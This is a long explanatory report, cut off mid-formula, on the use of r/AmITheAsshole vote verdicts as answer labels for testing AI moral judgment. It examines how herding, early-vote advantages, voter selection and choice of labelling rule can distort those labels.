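# Herding, voter selection and early votes in the crowd verdicts used to grade AI judgment

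## How a community verdict becomes the correct answer for an AI

Researchers usually test an AI model by giving it questions whose answers they already know and counting how often it gets them right. Answers are easy to find for arithmetic, but there is no standard answer key for everyday moral questions, such as who behaved badly in a quarrel over a wedding invitation. Since about 2020, many researchers have instead taken their answers from online communities where strangers read about such quarrels and vote on who was in the wrong. Their main source is the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) drew 369,161 posts and 11 million comments from it for *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, and they call it the largest known online collection of such dilemmas.

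A researcher downloads posts, each with its verdict label, the single judgment attached to the post (for example, "you are the asshole"). The researcher then shows the model a post without its label, asks who was at fault, and checks the answer against the label. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) takes its human verdicts from the forum's tags, leaves out posts tagged as needing more information, and converts the other tags to a two-way judgment. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025, which are recent enough that the models are less likely to have been trained on them. Other researchers use the labels to measure how readily chatbots flatter their users, and developers train models on preferences inferred from Reddit upvotes.

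All this work uses vote counts as the correct answer. But voters can see one another's votes, they aren't a random sample of the public, and readers mostly see the comments that already have the most votes.

### The forum and its verdicts

The photographer Marc Beaulac started the forum in 2013, after arguing with female colleagues about the temperature of their office. He wanted a judgment from somebody outside his own circle, according to WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA*. The forum had 24.5 million members by August 2026, and *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) puts its traffic at 2.8 million visitors a week.

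A member writes a post about a conflict. The title begins with "AITA" ("am I the asshole") or "WIBTA" ("would I be the asshole"), and the story that follows is typically about 400 words long. *SCRUPLES* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2021) describes a poster who told a door-to-door insurance salesman "Sorry, not interested" and shut the door before the man could speak. A friend thought this was rude. All seven verdicts counted were in the poster's favour.

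Commenters give their verdicts in a code. YTA ("you're the asshole") blames the poster. NTA ("not the asshole") clears the poster and usually implies that the other party was at fault. ESH ("everyone sucks here") blames everybody, NAH ("no assholes here") blames nobody, and INFO means the commenter needs more detail before judging. Goglia and Vega (2024), in *Structure and dynamics of growing networks of Reddit threads*, describe the voting rules, which a bot pins to the top of every discussion. A valid vote is a comment that replies directly to the post within 18 hours and contains exactly one code. Under these rules, readers should upvote verdicts they agree with and downvote only spam, abuse and off-topic comments. Reddit has no way to detect why someone voted, and a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. After 18 hours the bot attaches a tag, called a flair, that gives the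 forum's official verdict.

The community finds most posters not at fault. The bot's log for 1 November 2022 to 3 April 2023 shows NTA ("not the asshole") on 72% of posts, YTA ("you're the asshole") on 16%, NAH ("no assholes here") on 5%, ESH ("everyone sucks here") on 4% and INFO ("not enough info") on 2%. Posts drew about 140 comments each. The comment that ended up with the most votes appeared, on average, 14.5 minutes after the post.

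The proportions vary with the year and the choice of threads. Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, counted 65% NTA in 2018 and 55% in 2019, whereas Goglia and Vega found 80% among the high-scoring threads they collected in autumn 2023. Anyone reading a model's score needs to know the figure for the posts it was tested on, because a program that always answered "not the asshole" would have matched 72% of the labels in the bot's log. Real classifiers have done worse. Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the label from the post. It was right 62% of the time, although about three quarters of the posts had a favourable label.

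The verdict can also affect the text a model is given to judge, because posters often edit their stories after comments come in, and the edited version may respond to the verdict. Lourie and colleagues guarded against this by recovering the original text from a copy that a bot saves in the comments. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues found some support for the concern, since posts containing the word "edit" were more likely than average to carry an unfavourable label.

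### From a thread to a label

Published accounts disagree on how the bot chooses the verdict. Nguyen and colleagues, citing the moderators' FAQ, write that it copies the code of the comment with the highest score. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, cite the moderators' rules page and write that the bot adds up the upvotes of all the comments that share a code and picks the code with the largest total.

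More sources report that the top comment decides the verdict. *The blame game* (2023) describes this rule, as does WHYY in its report on the founder. The forum also awards a point to whoever wrote the highest-voted judgment, which fits the top-comment rule but is compatible with the other one too. Sources also differ on the waiting time. The Ringer (2020) describes a bot that calculates a consensus after 24 hours, so the rule may have changed over the years. Stagkos Efstathiadis and colleagues give 18 days, which is probably a slip for 18 hours. The top-comment rule is likelier, but the question remains unsettled even though the verdicts are widely used as an answer key.

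Many researchers ignore the bot and work out the verdict themselves. The simplest method is a comment tally, which counts each verdict comment once, regardless of upvotes. Lourie and colleagues tallied the direct replies to 32,766 posts and used the most frequent verdict as each post's label. The median post had only eight verdicts. The alternative is a vote-weighted label, which is either the verdict of the top comment or the verdict whose comments have the most upvotes in total.

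The choice of how to count verdicts can reverse the answer. In an invented thread with 100 verdict comments, sixty say YTA and have 3,000 upvotes in total, 2,500 of them on a single comment. The other forty say NTA and have 4,500 upvotes in total, with no more than 2,000 on any one comment. The verdict is YTA if it comes from the most common label or the top comment, but NTA if it comes from total upvotes.

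| Labelling rule | YTA | NTA | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment tally | 60 comments | 40 comments | YTA |
| Top comment | 2,500 upvotes | at most 2,000 upvotes | YTA |
| Summed upvotes | 3,000 upvotes | 4,500 upvotes | NTA |

The thread is not corrupt or even very unusual. One YTA comment drew many upvotes, and the other 59 averaged eight or nine each. Readers who favoured NTA spread their upvotes over many comments and so lost the top spot, much as two similar candidates can split a vote and let a third win. The consensus level, meaning the share of verdicts on the majority side, does not settle which verdict is correct. It is 0.6 for YTA by the comment tally and, if upvotes count as verdicts, 0.6 for NTA by the upvote sum. The same NTA answer from a model is therefore wrong by two of the rules and right by the other.

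Merging the codes can also flip a label. Chen and colleagues combine YTA with ESH, and NTA with NAH, before they look for the majority. If 40 commenters write NTA, 35 write YTA and 25 write ESH, Lourie and colleagues' method clears the poster because NTA is the most frequent single verdict. Under the merged codes, 60 of the 100 commenters hold the poster at fault. *The blame game* avoids the question of whether to merge by discarding every post whose label is neither YTA nor NTA, which removes many of the cases in which blame was shared or absent.

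### Herding, early votes and voter selection

Besides the arithmetic there is the matter of how the votes came about. Three distortions matter most.

Herding is a change in a person's vote or judgment caused by seeing how others voted or judged. Chen and colleagues showed in a randomized experiment that it happens with exactly this kind of dilemma. Their 2,159 participants each read two posts from the forum, gave a verdict and a confidence rating, and then answered again. In between, some of them saw what share of the forum's commenters had agreed with them, and a control group did an unrelated task. In the control group 5.3% of judgments weakened, meaning that the person switched verdict or became less confident. Among those who saw the split the figure was 15.9%. They had read no arguments, only numbers. (Confidence also rose more often than in the control group, so the display did not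 simply make people doubt themselves.)

People need not move towards the majority. Goglia and colleagues compared comments from before and after the official verdict appeared, and found that the later ones diverged from it somewhat, though they tended to agree with it on whether to blame or clear the person. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because only about 1% of users posted another verdict after the announcement. The comparison is therefore largely between different people, and the later commenters may have differed from the start.

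The early-vote effect is the lasting advantage that the first votes or first comments gain through greater visibility, herding or both. *What Is Reddit?* explains that Reddit by default puts the highest-scoring comments at the top, so once a comment gets ahead, later readers see it first and can upvote it before any other. The timing on r/AmITheAsshole suggests such an effect. Winning comments appear an average of 14.5 minutes after the post, a little over 1% of the way into the 18-hour voting period, whereas verdicts posted as direct replies came about three hours after the post on average in the threads that Goglia and Vega studied. It is harder to tell whether these comments win because they are early, since practised commenters may be both quicker and better at writing what the forum likes. Separating the two explanations takes an experiment.

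Voter selection is the difference between the people who vote or comment and the population whose judgment the label is taken to represent. Reddit's users are young. Yudkin and colleagues cite a figure of 44% aged 18 to 29. Only about half of the participants in a forum thread write a verdict, which narrows the group further.

The labelling rules are vulnerable to these distortions in different ways. A top-comment label is the most open to the early-vote effect, since one comment that happens to get early upvotes can decide the label. Summing the upvotes for each verdict reduces the effect of that luck, but if the first few comments happen to agree, their shared verdict keeps the whole advantage. Summing also lets a reader who upvotes twenty NTA comments count twenty times. Herding affects both kinds of vote-weighted label, because voters can see which comments are already ahead.

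A comment tally avoids the direct effect of visibility because upvotes don't change the count. Herding still affects the tally when people read the leading comments before writing their own. Lourie and colleagues counted only direct replies to the post, partly to make the judgments more independent. This excludes arguments lower down the thread, but someone who replies directly may still have read other comments first. Unlike the official label, a tally from an archived thread also includes comments written after the verdict appeared next to the title, unless the researcher cuts it off at 18 hours.

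Voter selection affects every method of counting, since a tally represents only the people who bother to write a verdict and a vote-weighted label represents only those who bother to vote on one.

### Why trust a crowd at all

The classic reason is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a question has one right answer out of two, that each of *n* voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) has the same chance *p* of getting it right, and that they vote independently. The chance that the majority is right is then the sum of

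C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this chance climbs towards certainty as the crowd grows. Voters who are each right only 60% of the time give a correct majority about 73% of the time when there are 9 of them and about 99% of the time when there are 141, roughly the number of comments on an average post. Mediocre judges can thus add up to an excellent court, and it is easy to see why a label with a hundred verdicts behind it looks solid.

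The theorem also implies that when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger crowd is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because the story misleads most readers in the same way, the majority is right about 27% of the time with 9 voters and less than 1% of the time with 141.

Independence is the assumption that a public forum most plainly breaks, and there is a simple formula for the cost. Let ρ be the correlation between any two voters' chances of being right, so that ρ is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always stand or fall together. If a single vote has variance σ², the share of correct votes in a crowd of *n* has variance (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Independent voters would give σ²/n. The correlated crowd is therefore as informative as a smaller independent one of size

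n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With 140 votes and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent votes is 140 divided by 14.9, or about 9. Adding voters barely helps, because this number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which here is 10.

The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, not a measurement of the forum, and it is small enough that hardly anybody reading a thread would notice it. Two independent voters who are each right 60% of the time give the same verdict on 52% of posts. At a correlation of 0.1, they agree on about 57%. The formula describes how much the vote share varies, while how often the majority is right depends on the exact pattern of the correlation. In simple cases, the majority is right less often when the vote share varies more. If the voters' chance of being right varies from post to post around 60%, just enough to produce this correlation, the majority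 of even an enormous crowd is right on only about three posts in four, which is close to the result for 9 independent voters.

Herding is one reason people's judgments are correlated, and a researcher can reduce it by collecting judgments in private. Some correlation would remain, because people of similar age and background share blind spots, and every reader of a post sees the same one-sided account from someone with an interest in the outcome.

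### What "correct" presupposes

Condorcet's voters are judging a question that already has a correct answer before they vote. The weight of an ox and the guilt of a defendant are uncontroversial examples. The claim that there is also a correct answer to whether somebody was an asshole needs an argument, and that argument depends on what the label is for.

Lourie and colleagues place their work in descriptive ethics, which studies the moral judgments people actually make, and leave aside prescriptive ethics, which asks what is right. On a descriptive reading, a label is correct if it matches what the members of some community think. If that community is the forum's own commenters, a full count of their verdicts is close to correct by definition. If it is the adult population of the United States, the commenters are a badly drawn sample. Voter selection is then the main threat to the label's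 accuracy, and a larger thread does not fix it.

A prescriptive reading requires the further assumptions that each case has a right answer on its merits and that ordinary commenters are better than chance at finding it. One can reasonably believe both, since many posts are not hard and most people can tell that reading a partner's private messages needs some excuse. But the votes cannot confirm the second assumption, because a crowd that is reliably wrong would produce threads as lopsided as those of a crowd that is reliably right.

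Some posts may have no single right answer. Reasonable people weigh a promise to a friend against a duty to a parent differently, and Lourie and colleagues treat such disagreement as a part of moral life that a model should learn to predict. For these posts, a label such as NTA, won by 52 comments to 48, is false even without herding, because it presents a disagreement as a settled answer.

It is also somewhat unclear which question the commenters are answering. "Asshole" describes character as much as conduct, and Yudkin and colleagues acknowledge that the word may lead people to judge the person instead of the act. In a follow-up study, they report that the forum's evaluations closely match moral judgments. That is reassuring about posts in general, but a commenter could still write NTA to mean that the poster was within their rights, while also thinking the poster was unkind.

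If a researcher asks a model to predict what the forum decided, an answer that differs from the label is clearly an error. But most of these tests ask who was in the wrong, and then a different answer is a mistake only if the crowd judged the case correctly.

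## Experiments that planted random votes on a news site and on Reddit

Researchers can assign some early votes at random to test whether early votes make a comment win or merely go to good comments. Comments that get a random vote are on average no better than those that don't, so if they end up with higher scores, the extra vote must be the cause.

### One vote on an unnamed news site

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a randomized experiment on a website where people comment on news stories and vote on one another's comments. They can't name the site for legal reasons, but Aral told MIT News that it works similarly to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to receive an upvote, a downvote or, in the control group, no added vote.

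The next person to see a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the next person to see an untouched one. This increase is relative, so if 5 viewers in 100 would normally have upvoted a comment, between 6 and 7 would do so after a planted upvote. The advantage grew as more people voted, and the comments with planted upvotes finished with ratings 25% higher on average.

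A planted downvote attracted more downvotes, but also upvotes from people who apparently thought the comment had been treated unfairly, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. Aral attributes this to people being more sceptical of negative opinions than of positive ones. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who was not involved, suggested to MIT News that the site might have friendly comment threads, in which case the difference between upvotes and downvotes would be specific to that site.

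An extra upvote can raise a comment's score without changing anyone's opinion of the comment. It may draw attention to the comment, so that more people vote, and on a site where most votes are upvotes, more voters mean a higher score. If four in five votes are upvotes, ten more voters add eight upvotes and two downvotes, which raises the score by six.

Muchnik and colleagues found that both higher turnout and changed opinions contributed to the effect. Taylor's blog post about the study, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains how they told the two apart. They could follow the same users across many comments and see whether each one upvoted, downvoted or abstained. The planted votes brought out more voters, but the researchers found little sign of a change in the kind of voter, such as a larger share of people who upvote everything. Yet the proportion of upvotes changed within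 groups of users. Taylor concludes that changed opinion was at least one significant part of the effect, but does not say how large a part.

Herding also varied by subject, appearing in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not in those on economics, IT, general news or "fun". The reason is unclear, and this list alone is not enough to predict whether herding would occur in judgments of family quarrels. Chen and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence on that point. People in it softened or switched their moral verdicts after seeing how a forum had split.

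### The same lottery on Reddit

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, repeated the experiment on Reddit, with posts as well as comments. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, a program found the newest post on the site and randomly assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. A second program did the same with the newest comment on whichever post was then rising fastest. The programs cast each planted vote after a random delay of up to sixty minutes. Four days later they recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote before comparing the groups.

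| Experiment | Items | Effect of one upvote on the average final score | Effect of one downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues, comments | 101,281 | +25% | No lasting effect |
| Glenski and Weninger, posts | 93,019 | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| Glenski and Weninger, comments | 96,486 | No significant effect | −37.4% |

Glenski and Weninger's introduction gives the number of Reddit comments as 128,316, but this report uses 96,486, the sum of their group counts. The difference of 31,830 is exactly the size of the downvoted group, so the larger total probably counts that group twice.

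More seriously, the breakdown also shows that 35,704 comments received an upvote and only 28,952 served as controls, although each comment was supposed to have the same chance of landing in any group. Equal odds would almost never produce a gap that large in a sample of this size. Either the assignment was uneven or more comments dropped out of some groups than others, for instance because users deleted them. If the comments that dropped out were unusual, the comparison is biased. The three groups of posts are close to equal in size, so the results for posts are more trustworthy.

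An extra upvote raised the average final score by 11%, but most posts gained nothing. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports that upvoted posts averaged a little over 32 points, which implies about 29 for the control group. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015), an earlier paper on the post experiment, gives a median final score of 2 with or without the extra upvote, and 1 after a downvote. The gain came from the few posts that became very popular. An upvoted post was 7.9% more likely than a control post to reach 1,000 points and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000.

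A top-comment label depends on which comment scores highest, so extreme scores matter more than the median. A planted downvote cut a comment's chance of a very high score by 46.6%, while a planted upvote hardly changed it.

The null result for upvoted comments concerns average scores, and a few enormous scores can hide a small effect on an average. When Glenski and Weninger compared the groups by rank, which gives such scores no special weight, the upvoted comments did differ significantly from the controls. The difference faded as the delay before the vote grew, and it was no longer significant when the vote arrived an hour late. Early votes therefore seem to matter more for comments than for posts, where the delay made little difference to the average score. On r/AmITheAsshole, the eventual winning comment appears about 15 minutes after the post, so much of the outcome may be decided within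 that hour.

### Why Reddit users did not correct the downvotes

Other users offset a planted downvote on the unnamed news site but not on Reddit. The most plausible reason is that the two sites order comments differently.

The news site listed comments by time, so a planted vote changed the number next to a comment but not its place on the page. Reddit ranks comments by their votes, so a vote there changes both the number and the place. By default, it also shows only the top 200 comments in a thread. In a long thread, a single downvote can push a new comment out of view, and users can't correct an unfair vote on a comment they never see. Glenski and Weninger think this is probably why the downvoted comments did so badly, but they did not record where each comment stood on the page, so they could not check.

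Friendship may also have played a part. Users of the news site could mark one another as friends or enemies, and Watts describes the correction as friends stepping in. Such ties are rare on Reddit, where Glenski and Weninger found that more than 99.9% of comments replied to somebody the writer had never replied to before.

Timing is a weaker explanation. Muchnik and colleagues planted each vote as soon as the comment appeared, whereas the Reddit votes came up to an hour later. But Reddit comments that were downvoted immediately also finished significantly lower than the controls, so the delay can't explain why the downvotes lowered scores.

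All three explanations are guesses after the fact, since neither team varied the ordering or the friendships separately. Glenski and colleagues wrote in their 2015 paper that the reason for the difference was unclear. The effect on comments may also be weaker on r/AmITheAsshole than on Reddit as a whole. An average thread there has about 140 comments, which is under the 200-comment limit, so a downvoted verdict moves down the page but stays visible. Effects also differed between communities. Of the 500 forums with the most posts in the experiment, 22% showed a significant effect of upvotes on posts and 21.6% showed a significant effect of downvotes.

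### Being seen and being believed

These experiments do not show how much of an early vote's effect comes from persuading later voters and how much comes from making a comment more visible. Only persuasion changes anybody's judgment. A forum could stop the persuasion by hiding the scores, but it would have to shuffle the comments to remove the advantage of visibility.

Lerman and Hogg (2014), in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, measured the effect of visibility by itself. They paid people on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to look through 100 science stories and recommend the ones they liked. Participants couldn't see how many recommendations a story already had, and the groups differed only in the order of the list. In one group each person saw a new random order, in others everyone saw the same fixed order, and in others the most recommended stories came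 first.

Stories at the top received about five times as much attention as stories further down. When the order was random, the most appealing stories were only about four times as likely to be recommended as the least appealing ones. An unappealing story in first place could therefore compete with a very appealing one in the middle.

Early luck had a lasting effect when stories were sorted by popularity. After about 50 people had voted, the order of the list had nearly stopped changing, so later voters saw much the same stories at the top. Lerman and Hogg ran this version twice, with the same stories and separate groups of similar voters. Among the most appealing quarter of the stories, they found no reliable relationship between a story's votes in one run and its votes in the other. When they instead moved a story to the top each time somebody recommended it, the votes followed the stories'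 appeal more closely and the two runs agreed better.

Reddit, which ranks by votes, is closer to the version that put the most recommended stories first. But Reddit also displays the scores. Hogg and Lerman (2014), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, tested what displayed scores add, by showing next to each story how many people had already recommended it. They did this with the fixed order and with the order by latest recommendation, not with the order by popularity. To isolate the effect of the numbers, they first needed to know how many votes each story would have received without them. They assumed that

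chance of a vote = visibility of the position × appeal of the story

and estimated both quantities from people who had seen the stories in random order with no scores. Stories displaying the highest scores beat this prediction by enough to collect about twice as many votes as stories displaying the lowest. The corresponding ratios were about three for appeal and four for position. The top group is small, at 165 showings against more than 76,000 in the bottom group, so the factor of two is approximate. Still, position seems to have mattered more than the displayed score.

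The scores did change what people thought, however. Some participants clicked through to read a whole story before deciding. They recommended half of the stories they opened when no scores were shown, and 66% when scores were shown. The same stories also did better with scores when the researchers compared them one by one, so the scores hadn't merely steered readers to better stories. Position can't explain the increase either, because these readers had already found and opened the story.

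A well-known experiment with pop songs shows the combined effect of persuasion and visibility. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the song and band names. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

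In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order, so that only the download counts, not the positions, could influence people. The hits were bigger than among visitors who saw no counts, and different worlds had different hits. In the second version, the site listed the songs in order of downloads, and both effects grew stronger. The best songs, judged by what people chose without seeing any counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could end up anywhere in the rankings.

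The stronger effect in the second version may be due more to the order of the list than to the numbers. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) finds that people favour the first items in a randomly ordered list more strongly than AI agents do. If this also holds when the list is ordered by popularity, position explains part of the concentration on a few winners, and a much larger part among people than among agents.

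Even false counts had an effect. In an experiment with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the popularity ranking so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

A thread on r/AmITheAsshole is like a single Music Lab world. Each post gets one thread, one set of early commenters and one label, and nobody can rerun it to see whether the label would be the same. If verdicts behave like songs, posts on which readers would overwhelmingly agree in private would usually get the same label in a rerun, while luck would decide many of the others. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which is based on Reddit scores, uses comment times to limit the advantage of being early.

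### How long a first vote lasts

A small model makes it possible to put numbers on this. It is an illustration and not an estimate of what happens on any real site. Let *q* be the chance that a voter who sees no earlier votes would vote positively, and let γ (gamma) be the weight that voters give to earlier votes, from 0 for complete independence to 1 for pure copying. After the first vote, each vote is positive with probability

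(1 − γ) × *q* + γ × (share of positive votes so far).

Suppose that after *n* votes the positive share is expected to be some distance *d* above *q*, because the first vote happened to be positive. The next voter's chance of voting positively is then γ*d* above *q*. Averaging this vote in with the others leaves an expected distance of

*d* × (*n* + γ) / (*n* + 1).

Multiplying these fractions together, starting from *n* = 1, gives the part of the first vote's pull that survives.

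| Weight on earlier votes (γ) | After 10 votes | After 100 votes | After 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 11% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 43% | 27% |

When voters are independent, the first of 100 votes counts for 1% of the result. If voters instead give equal weight to their own opinion and to the earlier votes (γ = 0.5), it counts for about 11%. With *q* = 0.6, the expected positive share after 100 votes is then about 65% if the first vote is positive and about 53% if it is negative. The first vote's weight would fall to 1% only after nearly 13,000 votes.

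Even so, the influence of the first vote fades. In *Analytical and Empirical Study of Herding Effects in Recommendation Systems*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use the same equation for product ratings and prove that the ratings eventually settle at what people would have said independently, provided that γ stays below some limit less than 1. This holds even if somebody plants a finite number of fake ratings. Herding of this kind therefore delays the right answer without preventing it, but a forum that closes voting after 18 hours may not leave enough time for the votes to settle.

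The result also depends on voters responding to the exact split. Suppose instead that they notice only which side is ahead. Each vote is then positive with probability (1 − γ)*q* + γ if the majority so far is positive, and (1 − γ)*q* if it is negative. With *q* = 0.6 and a γ of only 0.2, the chance of a positive vote is 0.68 under a positive majority and 0.48 under a negative one. Because 0.48 is below one half, a negative majority tends to persist, even though 60% of the voters would have voted positively without seeing earlier votes.

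If voters judge for themselves whenever the votes are tied, the chance that such a crowd ends up permanently on the negative side is about 4% when the first vote is positive and 16% when it is negative. The chance rises to 28% if the first three votes are negative. Three votes are easy to arrange. Glenski and Weninger describe "vote nudging", in which someone asks a few friends to vote for a new post or comment, as the easiest and most common way to manipulate a site like Reddit.

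A correct majority is harder to overturn in clear cases. At *q* = 0.6, a wrong majority can sustain itself if γ is greater than about 0.17, but at *q* = 0.8, γ must be greater than 0.375. A wrong majority in this model is also narrow, at about 52% in the first example, so a low consensus level is a reason to doubt the label. It isn't a reliable test, though, because stronger herding would produce a larger wrong majority.

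It is hard to say which version is closer to a real thread. A reader who scrolls through fifty verdicts gets a fair idea of the split, but one who reads the top comment and then votes sees only which verdict is winning. The second version probably describes that reader better.

### When following the crowd helps

One can reasonably argue that none of this does much harm. Hogg and Lerman's participants finished about 20% faster when they could see scores, because they didn't have to read everything. The stories they recommended matched the crowd's independent preferences about as well as when scores were hidden.

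Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) argue in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems* that people can find better content when votes are visible than when they are private. They object that earlier researchers measured quality by what people chose independently, which ruled out in advance that influence could improve a choice. To get an outside measure of quality, they used teaching, where an explanation is good if people learn from it.

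The experiment used two short online courses, one on programming and one on styles of painting, with students recruited from Mechanical Turk. For each course, ten people answered questions and explained their answers. Groups of 25 then voted for the explanations they found good. In three of the groups, people could see the votes so far, with the leading explanations at the top. In a fourth, the votes were hidden and the order was random. About 100 new students per group then saw only the two explanations that the group had ranked highest for each question, and took a test.

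Students who learned from explanations chosen by visible voting reported significantly more improvement than students who learned from explanations chosen by hidden voting. They also reported more improvement than students who saw explanations that the researchers, acting as experts, had picked, but that difference is not significant under a stricter correction for the number of tests.

Test scores were also higher with visible voting than with hidden voting, but the difference was not statistically significant. Professors who graded the explanations without knowing about the experiment saw no difference in quality between the two sets. Each course had only one group with hidden votes, and that group may have picked badly by chance. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that visible voting improves a crowd's choices, though it is decent evidence that visible voting need not ruin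 them.

Even a stronger result would be hard to apply to moral verdicts, because the questions in the courses had right answers. A voter who had just worked out what a loop prints could tell whether an explanation of it made sense, however many votes it had, and a popular but muddled explanation would have shown up later in the students' scores. A commenter who follows the crowd in judging that a bride was wrong to leave her stepmother off the guest list has no such check, and neither does a researcher who uses that verdict as a label.

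The students needed only a couple of good explanations out of ten, so they learned no less if herding pushed a third, equally good one down the ranking. A verdict on r/AmITheAsshole, by contrast, is a choice between opposing answers. If early votes push the better answer down, the label is wrong, and a model that gives the better answer loses a point.

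## Who judges on r/AmITheAsshole, and how far that shifts the verdict

Private voting and a random comment order would not correct for voter selection. Its effect on the verdict depends on how unusual the forum's judges are and how differently everyone else would have judged. A badly skewed crowd reaches the same verdicts as a balanced one if the missing people would have agreed with it.

### From visitors to verdicts

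Figures for Reddit as a whole are a poor guide to who uses r/AmITheAsshole. In a survey that is now old, Pew Research Center (2013) found that 15% of male internet users aged 18 to 29 used Reddit, against 5% of women of the same age. But Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales (2024), in *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender*, describe the forum's users as particularly young, female and American. Giving women's verdicts extra weight to correct for Reddit's surplus of young men would therefore probably have made the forum's skew worse.

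Reddit reported r/AmITheAsshole as its most-viewed community in 2022, according to *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, but few readers vote. Glenski and colleagues estimated that 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote, but acknowledged that their data did not show this directly.

The estimate that 0.25% of daily visitors vote looks low for this forum, unless a few people vote a great deal. The forum has 2.8 million visitors a week, which means somewhere between 400,000 and 2.8 million on a given day, depending on how often each one returns. If 0.25% of them vote, there are 1,000 to 7,000 voters a day. But in the bot's log for the winter of 2022–23, published as *amitheasshole flairs*, posts averaged 445 upvotes, and the bot judged about 300 posts a day. Each voter would have had to cast between 19 and 130 upvotes daily on posts alone. This is only a rough check, because the traffic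 and voting figures come from different years. Outsiders can't check much more closely because Reddit doesn't reveal who upvotes, so the age, gender and nationality of the people who decide a vote-weighted label are also unknown.

Commenters are easier to study because each has a username. In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) counted 2.44 million people who posted or commented on the forum between 2014 and 2022. About 70% only commented, 21% only posted and 9% did both, so the judges and the judged are mostly different people.

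The people who post on the forum determine which disputes are available for grading AI models. Betti and colleagues found 33,421 judged posts in which the poster gave their gender and age. Women wrote 65% of these posts, and nearly half of the posters were between 19 and 26. A test built from the forum therefore largely measures how a model judges young people's disputes, as young people describe them.

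Some posts disappear before researchers collect them. The log records 445,160 moderator actions, such as removals and bans, over a period in which the bot judged 45,597 posts. Many of these actions probably concern comments, so they can't be used to calculate a removal rate for posts. Posters also delete their own stories, and those whom the forum has just called assholes have more reason to. In a hypothetical example, if the forum judged 80 of 100 posters "not the asshole" (NTA), and 10% of those 80 and 40% of the other 20 deleted their posts, the archive would hold 72 favourable verdicts and 12 unfavourable ones, raising the NTA share from 80% to 86%. Whenever posters judged to be assholes delete at a higher rate than the others, the remaining posters look more innocent than the original group.

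Researchers then discard more posts. Chen and colleagues kept only the 9,998 of 102,998 posts that had at least 50 verdicts. Botzer, Gu and Weninger (2021), in *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, also set a minimum of 50 comments. Busy threads may not be typical. On ten other forums, Botzer and colleagues found that posts had higher scores when the top comment sided with the poster. This fits the unusually high NTA share that Goglia and Vega found in popular threads on r/AmITheAsshole. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025), a dataset drawn from this forum and four similar ones, leaves out posts that the poster marked as edited. Edited posts tend to have less favourable labels, so this filter also skews the dataset towards posters judged innocent.

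### Commenters favour their own gender a little

Hou and colleagues tested whether a commenter's gender and age affect the verdict. Commenters rarely state either when they judge someone else. But many have also posted a story of their own, and posters customarily give their gender and age in a short code, such as "F29" for a 29-year-old woman.

Hou and colleagues searched 456,200 posts for these codes with both a fixed text pattern and a language model. The pattern could misread "I'm 24" as a man aged 24, and the language model sometimes guessed a poster's gender from the mention of a husband. The researchers kept only users on whom both methods agreed and whose posts were consistent with one another. This left 105,376 people, 72,921 (69%) of them women. The median birth year was 1998.

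They then looked for verdicts these people gave on posts by others whose gender and age were also known. The final dataset has 126,716 comments by 18,111 adults on 36,163 posts. Women wrote about 81% of the comments but made up a smaller share of the users.

A simple comparison of these comments would be misleading, because some stories win sympathy from everyone and some commenters are lenient with everyone. Hou and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, which has this form:

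log-odds of NTA = baseline + *a* × (same gender) + *b* × (closeness in age) + controls + post effect + commenter effect

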